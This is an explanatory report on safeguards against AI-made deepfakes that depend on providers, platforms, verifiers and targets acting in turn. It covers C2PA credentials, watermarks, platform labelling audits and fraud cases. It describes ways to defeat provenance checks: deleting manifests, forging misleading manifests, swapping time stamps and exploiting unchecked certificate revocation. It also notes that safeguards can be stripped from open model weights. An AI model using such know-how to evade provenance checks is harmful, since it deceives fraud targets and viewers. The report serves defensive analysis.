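# AI safeguards that depend on platforms, verifiers and potential victims taking action

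## How a safeguard can depend on other people

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) build some protections against misuse into their own systems. For example, a chatbot may decline to write malware, or a filter may block a prompt before the model processes it. A *dependent safeguard*, by contrast, is a measure against AI harm that works only if someone other than the AI developer takes a further action. A developer may hide a mark in every video its system makes, but the mark helps only if someone looks for it. The developer may also run a website for testing suspicious pictures, which helps only if people visit it.

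When a chatbot refuses to write a threatening letter, the intended recipient is safe from that letter without having to do anything or even know about it. The sender can still write one by hand. A hidden mark that a developer embeds does not protect anyone until someone else acts on it, and whether that happens is up to people the developer does not know.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can access them, and adaptation, meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Dependent safeguards do not fit neatly into either category. The paper counts watermarks and provenance tags among the safeguards a developer can enforce by keeping a model behind its own interface, and later lists content provenance and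 detection tools among society's defences against election manipulation. Both classifications seem right, because the developer does the first part of the work and relies on other people, who may not act, to do the rest.

### One fake video, from prompt to payment

Suppose a fraudster uses a commercial video generator to make a fake clip of an engineering firm's director announcing the purchase of a foreign supplier. The fraudster posts the clip on a social network under an account in the director's name, then emails the link to an employee in the firm's accounts department and asks them to pay the deposit that day.

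The company behind the generator has the first chance to act. Its system could refuse the request, which would end the fraud or move it to another generator. But firms often make clips of their own directors, and the prompt may look ordinary, so the system may produce the video. If it does, the company can still mark the video by attaching a record of its origin and hiding a signal in the picture. If the company does neither, anyone who later questions the clip will have no mark to check and will have to judge it by other means.

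Next, the social network receives the file. It is supposed to preserve the record, check for the marks and turn what it finds into a *label*, a visible or audible notice that content was made or altered with AI. If the network skips these steps, the clip looks like any other in the feed. The hidden signal may still be in the pixels, but it doesn't help the employee.

For the label to help, the employee then has to notice it while watching the video and understand what it means. The employee also has to connect it with a payment request that arrived separately by email.

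Whether or not the clip is labelled, the employee can check that it is real, most simply by ringing the director on a number the firm already has, or by running the clip through a detection tool. If the employee does neither, the payment goes through unless a colleague or the bank holds it. After that, the harm can only be repaired. The firm has to ask the bank to recall the money, someone has to report the clip, and the network has to take it down. If nobody reports the clip, it stays up and can be used in another attempt.

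A *chain* is an ordered series of steps, performed by different parties, that must all succeed for a dependent safeguard to prevent or reduce a harm. The example contains two chains. The first relies on the label and requires the generator's maker, the social network and the employee to act in turn. The second is the telephone call, which requires the employee to dial and the director to answer, and works just as well if nobody marked the video.

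In real frauds, the outcome can depend on whether the victim checks a request before acting on it. Fortune (2024) reported that an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of the chief financial officer and other staff. The employee put initial suspicions aside and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers. According to Dezeen, local police said that seeing familiar colleagues on the screen had reassured the employee, and the employee learned of the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters. The same check would have prevented the loss if the employee had made it before sending the money.

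A larger case is now before a New York court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces charges against three people over an alleged $129 million fraud on companies around the world. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the alleged scheme began with an email to someone in accounting in the chief executive's name. The employee then received a phone or video call with an AI imitation of the executive's voice and sometimes face, followed by a referral to a fake lawyer who supplied the bank details. Prosecutors have not proved any of this in court. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (2026) describes two banks' cases from the indictment. An employee at a New York investment bank authorised a wire in a fraud aimed at about $2.85 million, but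 the back office stopped it. Prosecutors do not explain why the back office stepped in. A month later, a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million to the same scheme.

The prosecutors also describe a handwritten script for the fake lawyer's calls. If an employee asked whether any colleague had also signed the confidentiality agreement, the caller was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. If the account is accurate, the group had worked out where a careful employee would try to check and had prepared for it. People can therefore sometimes miss a step in a chain because an adversary is working to make them miss it, and not only through bad luck or laziness.

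### Who has to act

Four roles recur in these chains. The *provider* is the company that develops a generative AI system or puts it on the market, in this example the maker of the video generator. The *platform* is a service that distributes content made by others, here the social network. A *verifier* is anyone who checks content or an identity before relying on it, such as a journalist, a bank or a court. The *target* is the person or organisation the harm is aimed at, here the engineering firm.

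One party can hold more than one role. The employee acts for the target and is also a verifier during the phone call. A target can also include several people who have a chance to act, which is what saved the New York bank. Another party is the *deployer*, a person or organisation that uses an AI system to make or publish content. An honest deployer, such as an advertising agency, can disclose its use of AI and keep the marks intact. In the example, the deployer is the fraudster, so a safeguard cannot depend on the deployer's help.

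### Marks, codes and detectors

Most of the technical measures in such chains concern *provenance data*, which is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. A *content credential* is a cryptographically signed record of provenance data that follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. C2PA describes the record as a set of statements about the file, such as when and where it originated, what was done to it and with which tools. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specifies that a reader's trust in those statements depends on who signed them, so a valid credential does not prove that the content is true.

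A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the content itself that a matching detector can find. It usually carries either provenance data or a reference number for looking it up. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes watermarks by who can read them. A provider may keep the detector for its own staff, license it to trusted parties such as journalists and platforms, or open it to everyone. That choice determines who can take the next step.

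A *fingerprint* is a short code that software computes from content and compares with stored codes to find copies or near-copies. The provider adds nothing to the file, so a platform has nothing to strip out, but someone must have stored the original's code beforehand. Watermarks and fingerprints can also serve as "soft bindings", which let anyone holding a copy of a file find its credential after the file has lost it (*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, 2026).

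A *detection tool* is a website or programming interface that checks submitted content for a provider's marks or estimates whether it is AI-made. Checking for marks works only if the provider marked the content. An estimate doesn't need marks, but it can miss a fake or wrongly label a genuine recording as AI-made. Both methods depend on someone becoming suspicious enough to submit the file.

### Acting before the harm and after it

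Bernardi and colleagues divide a harmful episode into the use of an AI system, the initial harm and the wider impact, and they classify adaptations by the stage they target. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or costlier, defence makes that use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact after the initial harm has occurred. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails tailored to a company's staff. The company could make staff contact details hard to find (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust the stolen files (remedy).

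The main distinction for the person who has to act is whether the harm has already happened. A call to the director has to come before the payment, and a computer's owner has to install a patch, an update that closes a software flaw, before an attacker exploits the flaw. In both cases the attacker largely sets the deadline. Reporting and removal come after the harm has begun. A person who finds a fake sexual image of themselves online has already been wronged, and a report can stop further viewing but can't undo the viewing so far. The person harmed also has to find the image themselves or rely on someone else to tell them about it.

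Whether a measure works as a defence can depend on its timing. A label that the social network adds to the director's clip within a minute of posting is a defence, but one added the next morning can only warn others, because the firm has already lost its deposit.

### Why developers and lawmakers use them anyway

Often no safeguard is available that works without the cooperation of strangers, even though one would seem preferable. In the example, the loss occurs in a bank's payment system, where the provider has no presence, some time after the generator has produced its output.

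The provider also lacks the context to tell whether a request is malicious. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) illustrate this with phishing emails, messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or file. The text of such an email may mention only an urgent deadline and an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model writing the email cannot access. They argue that the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use the output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of known bad web addresses. The argument also applies to the director's clip, since the firm's own communications staff might request an identical forty-second clip.

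Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual abuse material involving children is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to make it. They at first made the same exception for non-consensual intimate images, but changed their minds because a model cannot determine whether the person depicted consented. A developer can still refuse all nude images, which they consider an acceptable restriction, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to ruling out any level entirely and argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it. The two positions overlap, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want developers to keep training models to refuse some requests. Whether a blanket refusal is reasonable depends on how much it would restrict honest users, and refusing to make any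 video of people talking would restrict them heavily.

A refusal by one AI system doesn't stop people from using another. Bernardi and colleagues point out that some developers release models without safeguards, and that small teams with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can cheaply remove its safeguards. Capable models also quickly become cheaper to build. They cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, and a rival's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The blog Educated Guesswork concludes that managing misuse of open models means dealing with its downstream effects.

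This last reason, the existence of unguarded models, is a good argument for call-backs and patches but a weak one for marks. Young and colleagues warn that malicious content from open-source models will not carry credentials or watermarks. If a fraudster makes the director's clip on a downloaded model, the social network has no mark to read and cannot label the clip unless its own detector correctly flags it, but the telephone call works as before.

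The EU, California and China have passed rules that require providers to mark AI-made content. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also counts tools for other people as safeguards. According to the law firm BCLP, the code's example mitigations include "offering tools to other deployers of the model". Such measures don't interfere with honest uses of a system, as refusals often do. But they shift work onto other people, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society".

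The value of a safeguard can depend on whether other people use it, which its provider does not control. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (2026) says the usefulness of provenance signals depends partly on how the wider digital ecosystem adopts, implements and governs them. In *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* (2026), an interview with Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study, Microsoft concedes that nobody can stop certain platforms from removing the signals. A provider can test in its own laboratory whether a watermark survives compression or cropping, but those tests cannot show how many platforms will look for the watermark or how many employees will call to verify a suspicious request.

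## How content is marked and how the mark is lost

Suppose the company behind the video generator marks the fake clip of the director before the fraudster downloads it. It can attach a content credential, hide a watermark in the picture and store a fingerprint of the video. Those marks then have to survive whatever the fraudster and later handlers do to the file. The credential carries by far the most information but is also the easiest to lose.

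### How software signs and checks a credential

C2PA's technical name for a credential is a manifest. Version 2.3 of its specification (C2PA, 2026) describes how software builds a manifest from assertions, a claim and a signature.

The assertions are statements about the file, and every manifest needs at least two, according to a C2PA (2025) paper answering common criticisms. One lists what happened to the file, such as its creation or an edit, and the other ties the manifest to that file. An AI company can also state that a trained model produced the content. The signer vouches for the statements it makes itself, but not for material the software gathered, such as details a user typed in.

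A cryptographic hash ties the manifest to the file. The hash is a short string that software computes from the file's bytes, and it changes if even one of those bytes changes. C2PA calls this a hard binding. The manifest usually sits inside the file, and a hash can't cover the manifest that contains it, so the software skips part of the file, called the exclusion range, when it computes the hash.

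Next, the software creates the claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and signs it with a secret key. The signature protects the video as well as the assertions, because one of the assertions contains the hash of the video.

A signature alone shows only that someone with a particular key signed. To connect the key to a company or product, the signer includes a certificate from a certificate authority, as a secure website does. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts. The signer can also get a time stamp from an outside service to show that the signature existed at a certain time. C2PA encourages time stamps but does not require them, and a manifest without one stops being valid when the certificate expires.

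The recipient's software, for example the social network's, then finds the newest manifest in the file and checks the claim, the signature, the time stamp and any information about whether the issuer has revoked (cancelled) the certificate. Next, it checks the assertions and any earlier files they refer to. Last, it computes the hash of the clip it received and compares it with the recorded one. If everything passes, the recipient knows who signed the statements and that the hashed part of the file has not changed since, but not whether the statements are true.

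If the fraudster alters a frame of the clip, the hash no longer matches. If the fraudster rewrites the statement about AI, the signature fails, and only someone with the generator company's key can produce a new one in the company's name. But the fraudster can delete the manifest, and the video will still play. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) calls detaching a manifest from its content "trivial". The recipient then has an ordinary video file with no sign that it ever had a credential.

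### Finding the record again

A soft binding, which is a watermark or fingerprint that leads back to the credential, can recover some lost credentials if someone kept a copy of the manifest in an online repository. A watermark points to one particular manifest, but a fingerprint search is less exact because different content can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

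C2PA calls a credential with a soft binding "durable". Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, agrees with critics that signed metadata or watermarking alone may not be enough, and presents durable credentials as the solution.

They help, but they add steps. Someone has to store the manifest and keep the repository running, and the person checking has to know which repository to search. C2PA leaves each operator to set its own policies, and in 2025 its members were still discussing a decentralised way to find the right repository. Even a recovered manifest may not be enough to verify a copy, because it contains the hash of the original file. If the social network has since compressed the clip, the hashes will differ, and the checker can read the original's history but can't confirm that this copy still shows the same thing.

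### What each handler has to do

To keep a file's history intact, an editing program has to copy the old manifest into the new file, record the edits, compute a new hash and sign again. C2PA calls the earlier file an "ingredient" of the new one. A program that ignores the standard will leave either no manifest or an old one that no longer matches the file. A later signer can still add a new credential, but recipients then have to rely on that signer for the file's earlier history.

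A messaging app could preserve a credential by passing the file on unchanged, but many apps re-encode pictures. The blogger Sean Goedecke reports that an image sent as a Facebook message and then downloaded loses its manifest. Keeping manifests would take engineering time and increase storage costs, because each one adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a file and the large platforms store a great many files.

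When a social network processes an uploaded video, it typically makes several versions for different screens and connections. Each version has different bytes and therefore a different hash, so copying the original manifest across isn't enough. The network would have to sign a new manifest for each version and list the uploaded file as an ingredient. In the Microsoft study, Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore doing this and that they let users download the full manifest for closer inspection. Most upload paths currently strip credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

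A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so it loses any manifest attached to the original file. Only a watermark or fingerprint can still identify the content. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) simulated screenshots of 500 watermarked images by shrinking, compressing and enlarging them. The detector still read at least 90.6% of the hidden bits correctly in every image, compared with about 50% for guessing and the study's detection threshold of 75%.

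That is good evidence that one strong watermark survives ordinary handling, but not much evidence that it would survive a deliberate attempt to destroy it. The same paper cites a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks, and Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to defeat all three kinds of mark.

### When a result deserves high confidence

In the study, which Microsoft released in February 2026, Young and colleagues worked out what a checker might find if a company used all three marks together. They assumed the company generated and signed the content in a secure cloud service, and that its databases linked each watermark and fingerprint to the stored manifest. The attached manifest could match the file, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks each had five possible results, including a detector that did not respond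 and a manifest missing from the database.

The paper lists 60 combinations of results and rates 20 of them as high confidence. In 16 of these, the manifest is still attached and its hash matches the file, which is sufficient regardless of the other checks. In the remaining four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. This can happen when somebody has deleted the original manifest or replaced it with another. A fingerprint match without either of those results is never rated high confidence.

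High confidence here means that the file is an exact copy of what the signer signed and that nobody has changed the signer's statements. In Microsoft's scenario, the company could also vouch for the statements because its own service had made the content. It could not do so for content from a conventional camera or a personal computer working offline. A computer's owner usually has full control over its software and may be able to make it sign something false. The paper concludes that trustworthy records from such devices require protected hardware. C2PA now records a security level in signing certificates so that checkers can tell more secure devices from less secure ones, although platforms still have to decide how to show the difference.

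Some of the 60 rows in the table describe far more common cases than others, so 20 out of 60 is not a one-in-three success rate. The authors expect most files to produce no usable result until credentials become more widespread.

All the high-confidence results require an exact hash match. A clip that a social network has compressed no longer matches the hash in its original manifest, however well the watermark survives, so it would need a new manifest from the network. The paper also recommends that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic specialists. Under that policy, the accounts employee could submit the compressed clip and see no result, even though the detector had found the generator's watermark. This seems a serious drawback, but the paper gives a reason for accepting it.

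The study warns of "reversal attacks", which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. An attacker might use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly marks the result as modified with AI, and a checking site that reports only that AI was used then casts doubt on a real event, even though nothing was forged. The study proposes showing viewers a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed, so that they can judge whether the edit matters.

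In the opposite attack, the attacker gives a synthetic image a false record of having come from a camera. If the attacker has misused a genuine certificate, the defence depends on somebody discovering the misuse and on checking tools responding to it.

### The formal analysis of C2PA

Checking tools often don't take notice, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, included a researcher at the US National Security Agency and Neal Krawetz, a prominent critic of C2PA. They examined the C2PA specification, several checking tools and C2PA's product certification programme. They also carried out the first formal analysis of the core protocols, modelling the exchanges mathematically and looking for ways an attacker could interfere.

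In their reading, C2PA claims two security goals. Checking tools should detect tampering with the credential, and they should detect changes to the part of the file that the hash covers. The researchers add three goals that they consider essential for any such system:

- the signer and the checking tool should agree on the time stamp
- tools that use the same version of the specification and the same trust lists should reach the same verdict
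- tools should detect a change to any part of the file, including the exclusion range

They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five.

One failure, in the handling of revoked certificates, undermines all of them. When an attacker obtains a signing key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but this protects people only if their tools check whether it has been revoked. C2PA made this check optional out of concern for privacy. It permits only an online query about the particular certificate, which can reveal something about what a person is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer tools to download lists of revoked certificates, which they say protects privacy better, but C2PA forbids this.

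Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but the protection then failed at the checking stage. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another certified tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither tool mentioned the revocation.

An attacker needs a compromised key to exploit this fault, so the finding does not mean that anyone can forge any company's credential. Other faults require no such key. The signed data does not refer to the time stamp, and the researchers replaced one without the tools detecting it. A Google Pixel 10 Pro had stored a photograph's location in the exclusion range, and when the researchers changed that location, a certified tool displayed the false one. Under the C2PA specification, a signer vouches for a location only when it appears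 among the signer's own assertions, but someone looking at the tool's screen would have no reason to know this.

Some credentials stop validating even when nobody has attacked them. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

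C2PA's closest thing to a reply is the 2025 paper on criticisms, published seven months before the analysis. In it, C2PA argues that its certificates rest on technology that has been widely used for more than 30 years. It recommends that signers include proof of a certificate's status, and notes that they can add a time stamp later if the certificate hasn't expired. It also distinguishes the specification from products that implement it badly, and its certification programme is meant to address such poor implementation.

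Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound, but object to how C2PA has combined the components. For example, proof of a certificate's status is of little use if the checking tool is allowed to ignore it. They also report that certification relies largely on companies' own accounts of their products, and that no one examines how the products work. Some of their suggestions were adopted in the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

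They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. That seems right where a credential is meant to prove that something is real, because an attacker then has a reason to forge one. The faults matter less when an AI company uses a credential to disclose that its output is synthetic, because a fraudster who wants to hide the disclosure will usually find it easier to delete the credential than to exploit a weakness in it.

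### When the credential and the watermark disagree

A fraudster can also replace the disclosure with a misleading record. Nemecek and colleagues signed watermarked AI images with manifests that recorded an edit in a photo program but omitted the field for AI origin, which C2PA does not require. The manifests were cryptographically valid, even though the watermarks still identified the images as AI-made.

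The researchers submitted one such image to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. With an honest manifest attached, the site showed the image as AI-generated. With the misleading manifest, it showed the same image as human-edited, because the site doesn't check for watermarks. The researchers had made the certificate themselves, and the site warned that it didn't recognise the issuer. A certificate from a trusted issuer would have prevented that warning.

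None of the 60 combinations in Microsoft's study pairs a matching attached manifest with a watermark that leads to a record that doesn't match, though the study describes its table as illustrative rather than complete. The study's procedure also skips the watermark once the attached manifest has passed.

Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both the manifest and the watermark, then comparing the results. The software flags a contradiction if the detector finds an AI watermark but a valid manifest doesn't disclose the use of AI.

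They tested this on 3,500 images, all derived from 500 they had generated with Stable Diffusion XL, a publicly available model. One set of 500 had no marks, one had only a watermark, one had a watermark and an honest manifest, and one had a watermark and a misleading manifest. For the other three sets, they compressed the watermarked images, cropped them or simulated screenshots of them before adding the misleading manifest. The check classified every image correctly, including all 2,000 with contradictory marks.

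The test conditions made a perfect score easier to achieve. The researchers used a single, very robust watermark, knew what message to look for, and controlled both the signing and the detection. They didn't test genuine camera photographs. Once the detector can read the watermark, the rest is a simple comparison. If a weaker watermark did not survive editing, the false manifest would be the only mark left, and the joint check would accept it.

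Still, the comparison is easy where both tools are available, and it catches contradictions that either check alone would miss. Getting access to the tools is harder, because a platform would need detectors for many companies' watermarks, and companies may keep those detectors private. A person also has to investigate each contradiction, because the check does not show which mark is wrong. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes copy a watermark onto content where it doesn't belong.

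### What a missing mark proves

A checker often finds no mark, but that doesn't show whether the content is real, because many tools never add one. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labelling. Many cameras don't sign their pictures either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* dates the first consumer camera that signed its pictures to October 2023. An unmarked picture may be a genuine photograph, the output of an AI model that adds no marks, or a marked image that lost its mark when it was sent through a messaging app.

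A checker learns little from finding no mark, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 98 of every 100 genuine pictures on a platform have no readable mark, and that the same is true of 90 of every 100 AI-made ones. A checker who starts out thinking that a picture is equally likely to be either, and then finds no mark, should lower the probability that it is AI-made from 50% to about 48%. In a fraud, the checker would learn even less, because the fraudster has a reason to strip the mark or choose a model that doesn't add one.

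People may infer too much from a missing credential. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that missing C2PA metadata can itself lower trust in content. Young and colleagues expect such suspicion to grow as credentials become common, and worry about people who film human rights abuses on devices that cannot sign the footage. The employee in the accounts department could make the opposite mistake and take "no content credential" to mean that no AI was involved.

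## Platforms that must read the mark and show a label

Suppose the clip of the director reaches the social network with its content credential and watermark intact. Viewers can't see either, so the network's software has to find the marks, decide whether they warrant a label, and put the label where people will look.

### From upload to label

Some files reach a platform without a readable mark, even when nobody tried to remove it. Mantzarlis (2025) reports in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI-made video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped the metadata many services rely on. Cropping also removed it.

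If the metadata survives, the platform still has to read the format the AI company used. Some companies record the AI origin in a C2PA manifest. Others use Digital Source Type, a simpler, unsigned field from the photo metadata standard of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news industry standards body. A platform that reads only one of the two will miss files that carry only the other. In March 2026, according to IPTC, Instagram seemed to read the field but not the manifest, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked both but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests.

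A platform can also look for a watermark if it has the detector. TikTok (2025) says it uses an invisible watermark that "only we can read". According to Daily Mirror's *TikTok announces updates designed to increase transparency around AIGC*, TikTok adds this watermark to content made with its own tools and to uploads that arrive with a credential. If someone downloads such a clip, strips the metadata and reposts it, TikTok can still recognise it by the watermark, but YouTube can't because it doesn't have the detector.

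A classifier needs no mark because it estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced "new internal signals" starting in May 2026. YouTube now adds the label itself if a creator doesn't say whether they used AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic use of it.

A platform that detects AI in a post may still not give it a prominent label. YouTube reserves its prominent label for photorealistic content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered. For a cartoon or a lightly edited clip, it mentions AI in the expanded description. Meta has three labels, described in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content. At the time, Meta could add its basic "AI Info" label automatically only to still images. Video and audio got it if the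 uploader disclosed the use of AI. The two stronger labels, for content that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, required a decision by Meta's in-house policy staff.

The Board's case concerned a video that a Facebook page posted in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. The page claimed to be a news source, and the video appeared to show widespread destruction in Haifa. Six users reported it, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. Other software put it in a queue for outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. The post received more than 700,000 views. Meta's policy staff examined it only after the Board took up the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label.

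There were several ways to get a label in that case, but each required someone else to act first. The only one available at the time of posting depended on the uploader, who had the least reason to use it.

Platforms then convert the file for streaming, which usually removes its credential. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested this in October 2025 with one video from OpenAI's Sora, after confirming that the file had a credential. None of the eight platforms kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, but the disclosure was in a description that viewers had to click to open, and it did not mention AI.

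A later test found much the same loss. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded AI-made files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026 and then downloaded what they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its AI labels back into the file, including as a content credential. A platform can therefore read a credential and show the right label without keeping a signal in the file for the next platform to read.

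Even a correct label may be hard to find. Among the labelled posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, the label was directly visible on all TikTok and X posts, 82% of YouTube posts and 60% of Instagram posts. To see the label on the rest, viewers had to open the post's description. Some platforms may also find the mark but show no label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it.

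### What three audits found

Indicator ran the first large test of the whole process in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which poor coordination between companies can't easily explain. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

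In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test on the same five platforms, using more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

The 67% figure means that each platform recognised content from two of the three suppliers, not that any given file had a two-in-three chance of being recognised. According to IPTC's account of the results, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's. If the fraudster had made the director's clip with Google's generator and left the file unaltered, LinkedIn would very probably have labelled it and Pinterest very probably would not.

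Meta contributed to the failures as a generator as well as a platform. Indicator found that Meta's meta.ai tool did not seem to attach content credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The tool did fill in the IPTC field, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube were not reading it. IPTC proposes that every generator write both kinds of record, which seems sensible because generators can do this without waiting for any platform to change. This wouldn't fix everything, because OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA specification and not every platform could handle both. Indicator also found that the upload device affected the result.

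Rijsbosch and colleagues ran an upload test on 21 September 2026. They asked ten generators for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, so they got 17 files. They posted the files from an empty account with standard settings and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals.

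| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The rise in Instagram's labelling between the two audits is probably real. The audits used different sets of tools, but the September files included five from Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose tools Indicator had also used, and Instagram labelled all five. It also labelled videos automatically, which Meta could not do when the Oversight Board examined its process. Several of the files carried C2PA manifests, so Instagram has presumably begun to read the manifests.

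Whether a file got a label still depended heavily on which generator made it. All seven uploads of Gemini's files got one, but only one of seven did for Kling AI, whose files contained a different kind of metadata tag and a visible logo. YouTube did not label a video from OpenAI that had a valid credential, although it had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March. Yet it labelled a video from Luma with a visible logo but no machine-readable mark. The most likely explanation is that YouTube's new detection system detected something in the picture.

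### Posts that nobody made for a test

These audits were an easy test for the platforms. The testers used well-known generators, most of which mark their output, and did not try to remove the marks. Indicator writes that labelling known AI content should be easier than catching people who choose tools that add no marks. The audit figures are therefore best treated as close to an upper limit on how often platforms would label a fraudster's clip.

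The upload tests also did not measure how often platforms wrongly label real content as AI, because the testers posted only AI-made content. A platform that labelled every upload as AI would have scored 100%.

Another part of the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues comes closer to ordinary conditions. They collected 10,722 public posts from the same four platforms by searching for general words such as "war", "police" and "migrants", along with some AI-related terms, and examined 500 of them by hand. Among the 400 found through the general words, they identified 43 deepfakes. Following EU guidelines, they defined deepfakes as realistic synthetic content that could pass for authentic. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label, including labels the creators had added themselves. Among the deepfakes in the full sample of 500 that had view data, the median was 160,000 views.

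With only 43 cases, sampling error alone gives the 33% figure a range of roughly 20% to 47%. The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts where the researchers saw no clear signs, so the platforms sometimes had information the researchers lacked. The 33% is still well below the 61% in the same team's upload test. Unmarked generators and stripped metadata would explain much of the gap, though the two samples also differ in other ways.

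An earlier study, AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, found a much larger gap on TikTok. It followed 354 accounts that used automation to publish AI content, and counted more than 43,000 posts in a month. TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.38% of the content. Creators had added most of the labels that did appear, and 55% of the AI content had no label.

Legitimate businesses don't reliably disclose AI use either. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands by Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software. The company used its own detector to flag the files and has a commercial interest in a dramatic result. But even if half the flags were false alarms, only two of about 1,700 files would have disclosed AI use.

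Credentials are also rare on the open web. By July 2026, a crawler described in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* had checked 6,845 images and found a manifest in 15 of them, or 0.22%. The 15 came from seven news sites and IPTC's own site, which supplied four. One manifest no longer matched its image because the file had been changed after signing, and another had an expired certificate. At that rate, a platform would gain little at present by checking news pictures for credentials. The figure doesn't measure how often websites strip credentials, because the crawler did not look only for AI images and most of the pictures probably never had a credential.

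### What a platform gains and loses by labelling

Reading the marks takes engineering work, because a platform has to support several formats and versions, in addition to re-signing converted videos. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and only need to make it a priority. Quinn is not neutral, since IPTC promotes one of the standards, but Instagram's improvement within six months suggests that the technical obstacles were not very great. Hany Farid, a co-founder of a detection company, also told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

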